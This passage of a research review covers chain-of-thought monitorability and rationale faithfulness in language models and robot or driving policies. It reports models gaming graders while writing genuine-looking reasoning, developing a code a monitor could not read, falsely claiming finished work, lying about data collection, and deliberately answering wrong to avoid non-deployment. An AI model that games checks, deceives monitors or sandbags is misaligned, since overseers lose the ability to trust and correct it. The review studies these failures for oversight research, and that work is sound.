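The critic produced the most consistent policy but slightly reduced accuracy. Rewarding only an accurate path also raised full consistency, from 27.7% to 43.4%, even though that reward did not depend on the text. This is probably because the policy had learned to write texts that fit a good driver's movements, so its texts and movements agreed more often once it drove more like a good driver. Text and movement can become more consistent because both get closer to the same human example, even if neither affects the other.

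Gemini provided the labels used to train the critic and also rated the consistency in this table. A policy that learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly rates as consistent would therefore have scored well too.

The last experiment used 66 scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The policy trained with the critic produced text and a path that were both appropriate and agreed with each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about five scenes to three, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as 1.6 times better.

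The critic-trained policy's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its text did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to the hazard but the text didn't. This suggests that a bypass remained after training, since the hazard seems to have affected the movement without appearing in the text.

### Learning from reasoning and acting without it

If the text has so little effect while the car is driving, it may still have been useful earlier. Chen and colleagues investigated this with robot arms, in 121,500 simulated trials and 444 real ones. They considered three ways in which reasoning might help. Learning to write it could improve the network's internal representations, having it available could make the movements easier to learn, or the extra tokens could simply give the network more computation. They trained a different policy to test each idea:

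- *Full reasoning*: the policy writes its reasoning before every movement.
- *Dropout*: the training examples sometimes leave out the reasoning, so the policy can act with or without it.
- *Pre-training*: the policy first learns only to write reasoning, then only to move.
- *Scaffolding*: the policy sees the reasoning during training but never learns to write it.
- *Thinking tokens*: meaningless tokens take the place of the reasoning.

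On a standard set of 90 simulated tasks, the policy with full reasoning succeeded 90.8% of the time, and the dropout policy succeeded 89.4% without writing anything. Pre-training raised the success rate by 5.4 points over that of an ordinary policy, and scaffolding raised it by 2.9, while thinking tokens lowered it by 3.8. The benefit therefore came from learning to produce meaningful text, not from having more tokens.

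On the real robot, both the dropout and the pre-training policies beat the ordinary one, but full reasoning still did best. The dropout policy is the most informative, because the researchers could switch the reasoning text on and off in the same network. This made no difference to its success in simulation, but on the real robot the policy did worse with the text off, more often picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks were so narrow that the policy could memorise the reasoning for each one. The real tasks varied more, so the text may have supplied something the policy had not learned.

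Reasoning texts in the training data can shape a robot's policy, and the text that the policy writes as it runs can influence what the robot does next. A driving instructor's past comments may explain why a former pupil checks the mirror before braking, but the pupil would still check it if the instructor said something else today. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train another policy without the reasoning texts, and also remove or change the current text while the original policy runs.

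*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a clear example of how reasoning texts affect training. It describes ERVLA, a policy that learned from such texts. ERVLA succeeded on 86.9% of a set of altered simulated tasks, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the texts. On a harder benchmark, the rates were 53.2% and 40.9%. ERVLA writes no reasoning when it acts, so these gains can't come from text produced at that point.

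If someone asked such a policy for its reasoning anyway, the text might still be accurate, because the features the policy learned from the training texts could be a common cause of what it writes and how it moves.

The paper also compared types of text in a simpler policy that does write before it moves. The policy succeeded 19.0% of the time without text. Adding a description of the next movement raised this by 4.1 points, and adding the gripper's path across the image raised it by 4.8. Stating the goal lowered it by 1.2 points, and reasoning alone lowered it by 1.0. Reasoning helped only when combined with the movement description, and the two together added 5.2 points. The texts that helped most began to specify the action, as leaking rationales do.

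Text that does affect the movement can also make it worse. When the researchers trained the simpler policy on more and more machine-labelled recordings, its success rate fell on every set of tasks. They attribute the drop to errors in the text, which carry over into the movement that follows.

On real robots, ERVLA completed 55% of tasks and an older policy that writes its reasoning completed 24%. These two policies have different architectures, whereas Chen and colleagues used the same one throughout. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that full reasoning works best on a real robot.

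### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

A developer who wants the text to matter can add a step that makes it matter. Wu and colleagues noticed that their robot's plans were usually right and its movements often weren't. For example, it would write that it was going to pick up the soup and then take the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, works in three steps after the policy has written a plan:

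1. The policy generates ten candidate movements.
2. A simulator predicts how each one would end.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

This gives the plan a causal role even if the policy ignores it. Suppose the policy picks up the soup in 80% of its candidates and the cream cheese in 20%, whatever the plan says. Without the selector, changing the plan from soup to cream cheese changes nothing. With ten independent candidates and a selector that makes no mistakes, the probability that at least one candidate takes the cream cheese is

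1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The robot therefore takes the cream cheese about 89% of the time under the new plan and almost never under the old one. The text controls the movement through the selector.

A rationale can also match an action without controlling it if software keeps the action and discards rationales that contradict it. SEAL instead keeps the written plan and discards movements that contradict it, so editing the plan can change what the robot does.

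The control doesn't work if none of the candidates fits the plan, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges small details or hidden objects. GPT-4o is also shown only the start and the end, so it can't determine whether the robot followed the plan for the reason given, and a plan such as "pick up the soup" doesn't give a reason anyway.

SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and the camera angle, it completed 45%, over 17 points more than the next best method. All these tests took place in simulation, where copies of the same simulator could predict the results of each movement. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model would weaken the link between plan and movement.

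### Training the movement to depend on the text

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, tried to build the dependence into the policy. They suspected that policies ignore ordinary reasoning texts because a list of objects or a plan adds little to what the image and the instruction already show. Their method, ARC, uses texts that link the current situation to the next movement and its intended effect. Each text covers the state of the scene, why it matters, what will follow from it, the change the robot should make, the action, what to avoid and how much of the task is complete.

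A vision-language model wrote these texts from the videos in about 75,000 existing recordings. As with DriveMind, the texts explain movements that had already happened. They give a reason why a movement would be sensible, which may not be the human operator's reason for making it.

#### What attention weights show

Puthumanaillam and colleagues first examined the policy's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on other tokens. With older kinds of reasoning text, the part of the network that generates movements attended mainly to the image. With ARC's texts, it attended much more to the text, especially the parts that connect the situation, the intended effect and the action. They treat this as a diagnostic, not proof that the text affects the movement.

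That caution is justified because an attention weight shows how much one token takes from another, but not what later layers do with it. The hidden state at a word can also contain information from the image, so a network that attends to the word may be using the image indirectly. When researchers add up the weights for a whole text, a long text can get a large share simply because it has many tokens.

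In the DriveMind experiments, one policy gave 19% of its last-layer attention to its reasoning, 27% to the vehicle data and under 2% to the images while planning its path. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy relied on the vehicle data. But in the early and middle layers, the reasoning received more attention than the vehicle data. In a closely related policy, replacing the decision in the reasoning hardly affected the driving, so a text can receive a fifth of the attention and still have almost no influence.

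#### Penalising movements that ignore the text

Training on ARC's texts was not enough to make one of the two policies depend on them. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave it conflicting texts for the same image, its movements changed little. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training texts with texts that contradicted the recorded movement, and penalised the policy for making that movement anyway. If d is the distance between the predicted and the recorded movement, and m is a chosen margin, the penalty for one example is

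max(0, m − d)²

With a margin of 0.5, a movement at a distance of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.09, and any movement at a distance of 0.5 or more gets none.

This trains the policy to respond to the text, which ordinary imitation does not require, but it doesn't specify how. If the recording shows the robot putting a cup on the left shelf and the false text says "right shelf", the policy can avoid the penalty either by putting the cup on the right shelf or by dropping it. The policy has to learn the correct response from the other 95% of examples, where text and movement agree. The other policy, which has a larger language model, already moved differently when the texts conflicted, and the penalty did not measurably help it.

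ARC raised the success rates of the two policies by 46.8 and 50.0 points on simulated tasks that require reasoning, and raised the first policy's success rate by 82.2 points on real robots. These gains don't show how much the text contributes while the robot moves, because ERVLA also improved a great deal after training on reasoning texts, even though it writes none when it acts. The changes in movement under conflicting texts are better evidence that the current text has an effect.

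#### Rewarding mutual information

Developers could also reward the mutual information between the text and the movement for a given input, I(R; A | X), as Anwar and colleagues did for language models. As with a chain of thought, a positive value can show that the text affects the movement, but not that the text gives the reason for the movement.

The reward also favours varied movements. If a car can pass a traffic cone on either side, chooses each side half the time, and always names the side before it moves, the text carries 1 bit of information about the movement. At a red light, where a good policy always stops, the text carries no information about the movement, so the reward is zero even if changing the text would make the car drive on.

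In their driving experiments, Foutter and colleagues tried a related reward for text that helps predict the final answer. Training with this reward reduced the share of cases in which the car's stated decision matched its movement from 60.1% to 51.6% (fourth row of their results).

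## What an overseer can infer from an informative rationale

Overseers need an informative rationale to find out what a system did or is about to do, an accurate one to find out why, and a causal one to correct the system by editing its text. Each row of the table includes a mistake that comes from relying on the wrong relation.

| Overseer's question | The rationale has to be | A mistaken substitution |
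|---|---|---|
| What did the system do, or what will it do? | informative | The planner obeys the text "wet road", so an engineer reads the log of texts to find the slow trips. The text is the same on every trip. |
| Why did it do that? | accurate | The screen shows "pedestrian ahead" whenever the car brakes, so an engineer concludes that the car detects people. It detects painted stripes. |
| What will happen if I change the text? | causal | The text usually matches the braking, so an engineer types "obstacle" to stop the car. The brakes have their own signal, and the car drives on. |

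Researchers often treat reasoning text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake of discarding a text for failing a faithfulness test when it would have been good enough for detection.

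### Detecting behaviour from inaccurate reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes the strongest case that information is enough for detection. The study builds on Anthropic's hint experiments. A model gets a question it can't solve unaided and a clue to the answer, so a correct answer suggests that it used the clue.

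With multiple-choice questions, the model might have guessed. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on one such set without clues, the model correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had got wrong the first time. METR therefore switched to 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

The 131 clues ranged from an answer stated in metadata to an email exchange about a brainteaser. METR counted a clue as requiring reasoning if a model made to answer immediately gave the right number a probability of 1% or less. The three models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote a prompt that directed them to use the clue. Its main averages include only clues that the models then used at least 95% of the time.

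METR looked for reasoning that either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, it found only three where the model plausibly did neither, and in those the model may have solved the original problem instead. When METR counted only reasoning that acknowledged the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues.

To test detection, METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the maths problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with clues that the models could use without reasoning, it flagged 99% of the runs that used them, on average.

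An inaccurate rationale can still tell an overseer enough. In one set of runs, the prompt told the model to think like a caveman and to "feel" its answers from trees and stars. In one run, the model wrote that it divided 56,892 by 100, kept the remainder of 92, and then counted stars and stopped at 92. The answer didn't come from the stars, but a reader could still tell that the model was working out a clue, because the arithmetic was unrelated to the maths problem.

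These results have several weaknesses. The 21,272 runs reuse about a hundred clues, many of them similar, so the runs are far from independent. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts, and some of the strange wording may have made clue use easier to spot. METR's false-alarm figures support this concern. The detector wrongly flagged 12 of the 65 clue-free runs in which the model had to think like a caveman, but only 20 of the other 781.

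False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, only about one in 39 alarms from a detector with these error rates would be correct.

METR expects detection to work best for behaviour that is complex enough to need written reasoning. When a model reviews a CV, it might take the applicant's race or sex into account without leaving any sign in the text. Bürger and colleagues' medical experiments suggest that the problem extends further, since the patient's sex influenced diagnoses that required reasoning.

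### How much can a monitor gain from the reasoning?

Anwar and colleagues provide a mathematical account of this kind of monitoring. Let Y be the property that the overseer wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Y depends only on the input X and the action A. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the rationale R with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy is δ, and they prove that

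0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; R | X))

Here the information is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can ignore anything that doesn't help. The upper limit holds because the rationale can't make the best guess more reliable by more than the total amount it shifts the probabilities of the possible values of Y. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift in terms of how much information the rationale provides.

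The limit can be far above the real gain. In car 2, where the brakes follow the text 82% of the time, someone who sees only the road can predict the braking with 75.6% accuracy. Reading the text too raises this to 82%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. The text adds 0.12 bits (about 0.084 nats), so the formula allows a gain of up to 41 points.

A rationale can also be useful without making predictions more accurate. Suppose 1% of programs cheat, and a certain remark in the reasoning raises the probability to 10%. The most accurate guess is still that the program doesn't cheat, so δ is zero. But an overseer with time to inspect only a few programs should start with the ones that follow this remark.

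#### Why information about the action is not enough

Anwar and colleagues split the information that the rationale carries about the action into two parts:

I(A; R | X) = I(Y; R | X) + I(A; R | X, Y)

The information a rationale carries about an action has two parts. The first is about the property the overseer cares about, and the second is about everything else in the action. If the rationale carries no information about the action, the first part is zero, so the rationale can't improve an ideal monitor's accuracy.

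An informative rationale isn't enough for an overseer to detect cheating, because all of its information may be about other aspects of the action. Suppose a model says in its rationale whether it will use a loop or recursion, picks each half the time, and cheats equally often with both. The rationale carries at least one bit of information about the program but may carry none about whether the model cheated.

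Real monitors can also fail to use the information in a rationale. They may be unable to interpret the reasoning, for example because it is in code, or they may understand what the model will do but misjudge whether it counts as cheating.

#### Does post-hoc text count?

Anwar and colleagues remark that post-hoc text can also satisfy the necessary condition. This is true of the model that picks 7 while writing its rationale, and of systems that write the text after acting. It is false if the prompt alone determines the action, because the action then doesn't vary for a given prompt and I(A; R | X) is zero, however well the text supports the action.

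Anwar and colleagues assume a causal graph with an arrow from the reasoning to the output, which text written after the action doesn't fit. But their proofs require only that someone who already knows the prompt and the action would learn nothing more about Y from the rationale. This can also be true of a report written afterwards, so the same limits apply to it. Detection therefore doesn't require the text to have caused anything.

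### How researchers know what a monitor should find

To score a monitor, researchers have to know the right answer themselves. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe three types of evaluation:

- In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the action reveals the answer. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with them. The label is wrong if the task turns out to be possible.
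- In a *process* evaluation, experts list every way they know to solve a problem. One problem asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, was moving if it travelled 1,000 metres before it decayed. The experts found three solutions, so a model that gets the answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
- In an *intervention* evaluation, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own opinion to a medical case. If the answers change, the monitor has to find signs of that influence in the reasoning.

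Outcome-property evaluations test whether the text is informative. The other two kinds also test part of its accuracy, because they examine how the model reached its answer or what influenced it. None of them involves editing the rationale, so a high score doesn't show that a person could correct the model by editing what it wrote.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers, perhaps because what is hard to spot in a long program can be explicit in the reasoning.

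The clearest misses came from tasks with missing images or broken tools, where some models falsely claimed to have done the work. A model probably doesn't need to write out any reasoning to tell such a lie. In the other outcome-property evaluations, the misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels.

### Bounds on what a monitor catches

Intervention evaluations show the minimum share of answers that a change to the prompt influenced, but not which answers it influenced, a limit they share with Bürger and colleagues' experiments with patients' records. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model guesses on a question with four options when it has no hint, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time.

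Of 1,000 runs with the hint, 850 end with the hinted option, compared with 250 of 1,000 without it. So the hint must have caused at least 600 of the 850, or about 71%. Guan and colleagues give a monitor the full sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers, and a proportionally lower score if it flags fewer.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can overstate a monitor's causal recall, the share it catches of the answers that the model would not have given without the hint. Suppose the monitor flags 510 of the 850 hinted answers. In the best case, all 510 are among the 600 that the hint produced, and causal recall is 85%. In the worst case, the 510 include all 250 of the others, so the monitor catches only 260 of the 600, or 43%.

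If t is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and e is the minimum share that the hint produced, the general result is

max(0, (t + e − 1) / e) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, t / e)

The upper limit is Guan and colleagues' score. More runs make t and e more precise but don't close the gap between the limits. The gap disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, because e is then 1. METR's maths problems come close to this case, since the models had failed them ten times and were unlikely to guess the answers.

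This definition leaves out some of the hint's influence. In the example, the model follows the hint in 800 runs, but in about 200 of them it would have guessed the same option without the hint. In those runs, the hint affected how the model reached its answer but didn't change the answer.

The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained small models to describe how such changes to the prompt influenced them. For one model on logic questions with hints, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the same score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22, so the training may have improved or worsened the monitor's recall. Averaged over all tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and training method, and the lower score rose in 26. Guan and two colleagues published equivalent limits in the same month, October 2026.

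### When conditions change

A text that predicts an action well may stop doing so in new conditions, especially if the two match because they share a cause. Suppose fog reduces the accuracy of the screen's signal in car 1 from 90% to 60%, while the brakes' separate radar signal stays at 90%. The screen and the brakes then agree only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), down from 82%, and the information the text carries about braking falls from 0.32 bits to 0.02.

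If the same fog affects the text in car 2, the brakes still follow the text 82% of the time. The text predicts the braking as well as before, although the car now brakes for the wrong things more often. An overseer with only a log from clear days couldn't tell which of these would happen.

For language models, the new condition may be a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Anyone who expected a monitor to catch as much misbehaviour in Astra as in an earlier model would have been too optimistic.

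The match can also be weaker on easier tasks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer). Five reasoning models scored above 95% of the maximum on both. But the researchers used only hard problems that the models had solved, partly because reasoning on easy problems may be a justification written after the fact, so the scores are weak evidence about easy tasks.

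### When training rewards the text for looking right

Training can also break the link between text and action. Anwar and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on three tasks that were easy to cheat on. In the coding task, the model could see two of the three tests and write a program that passed only those. In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled.

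A second model, the monitor, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the attempt was genuine. In some runs, the first model also earned a reward for convincing the monitor. In others, it earned a further reward for I(A; R | X). The researchers estimated this by comparing the output's probability after the model's own reasoning with its average probability after 16 different chains of thought for the same prompt.

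| Task | Reward | Monitor's accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing the grader | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Coding | Also convincing the monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| Coding | Also information | 88.9% | 11.9% |
| Maths | Passing the grader | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| Maths | Also convincing the monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| Maths | Also information | 94.3% | 1.3% |
| Lean | Passing the grader | 16.0% | 85.1% |
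| Lean | Also convincing the monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean | Also information | 51.2% | 25.8% |

Rewarding models for convincing the monitor made the monitor much less accurate on every task. The models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat. On maths and Lean, the monitor was already unreliable when models were rewarded only for passing the grader, so misleading text can develop even when the text itself isn't rewarded.

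Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating, but the monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence that the text became easier to monitor. So little cheating remained that a monitor that always answered "genuine" would have been right about 88% of the time on coding, 99% on maths and 74% on Lean. The real monitor did about as well on coding and worse on the other two.

The amount of information in a rationale also doesn't determine how accurate a monitor is. On Lean, the estimated information was 0.019 nats both for models rewarded only for passing the grader and for models rewarded for faithful translations, but the monitor's accuracy was 16% with the first group and 79% with the second.

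One reason is that the estimate depends on how well the model can use its own text, which the monitor may not understand. In a separate experiment, a smaller model earned rewards for solving simple equations, for making the monitor expect wrong answers, and for information. In one of five runs, it developed a code that the monitor couldn't read. That run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model got most of the equations wrong.

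Clear writing doesn't show that a rationale is complete either. On the coding task, models rewarded only for passing the grader produced reasoning that scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility but 0.8 out of 4 for coverage. With the rewards for convincing the monitor and for information, coverage rose to 2.6.

Developers may apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out harder-to-measure effects. It expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

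### When the question is about motive

A rationale can match what a system did but give the wrong reason for it. In one of Fu and colleagues' scenarios, a model plays a product manager for an app that the company markets as privacy-friendly, although it collects users' data. The researchers added a warning to the prompt that the app might get fewer downloads unless the manager promoted privacy, and that fewer downloads would affect the manager's own promotion. They told the model to decide on that basis.

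The model wrote that it must not put downloads ahead of honesty. It then chose "Privacy and Security" as the selling point and stated that the app didn't collect data to analyse competitors. The reasoning named the selling point, so it predicted the choice perfectly, but it gave honesty as the motive even though the model then lied about data collection. Three monitors each judged this reasoning four times, and only one of the twelve judgments attributed the choice to the pressure for downloads.

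After being trained to describe such influences, the model made the same choice but wrote that the pressure for downloads was the reason. All three monitors agreed every time. The new explanation may be closer to the truth, but this is hard to know because one of the training methods gave its highest reward when the model made the expected choice and cited the added pressure. A model could earn that reward by citing the pressure every time.

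The model might also have promoted privacy without the pressure, because the original prompt already described the app as privacy-friendly. An overseer could test this by removing the passage about downloads and seeing how often the choice changes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that better scores on their measures don't establish that the reasoning has become more faithful.

Even a clear difference in a model's answers between the two versions of a prompt doesn't reveal its motive in a particular run. In one of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, the prompt tells a model that the developers won't deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In one run, the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another, it gave a wrong answer without writing anything like that. If wrong answers are more common with the warning than without it, some of them are probably deliberate. But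 the second answer could still be an honest mistake, and reasoning that contains a plausible error would predict the wrong answer equally well whether the error was deliberate or not.
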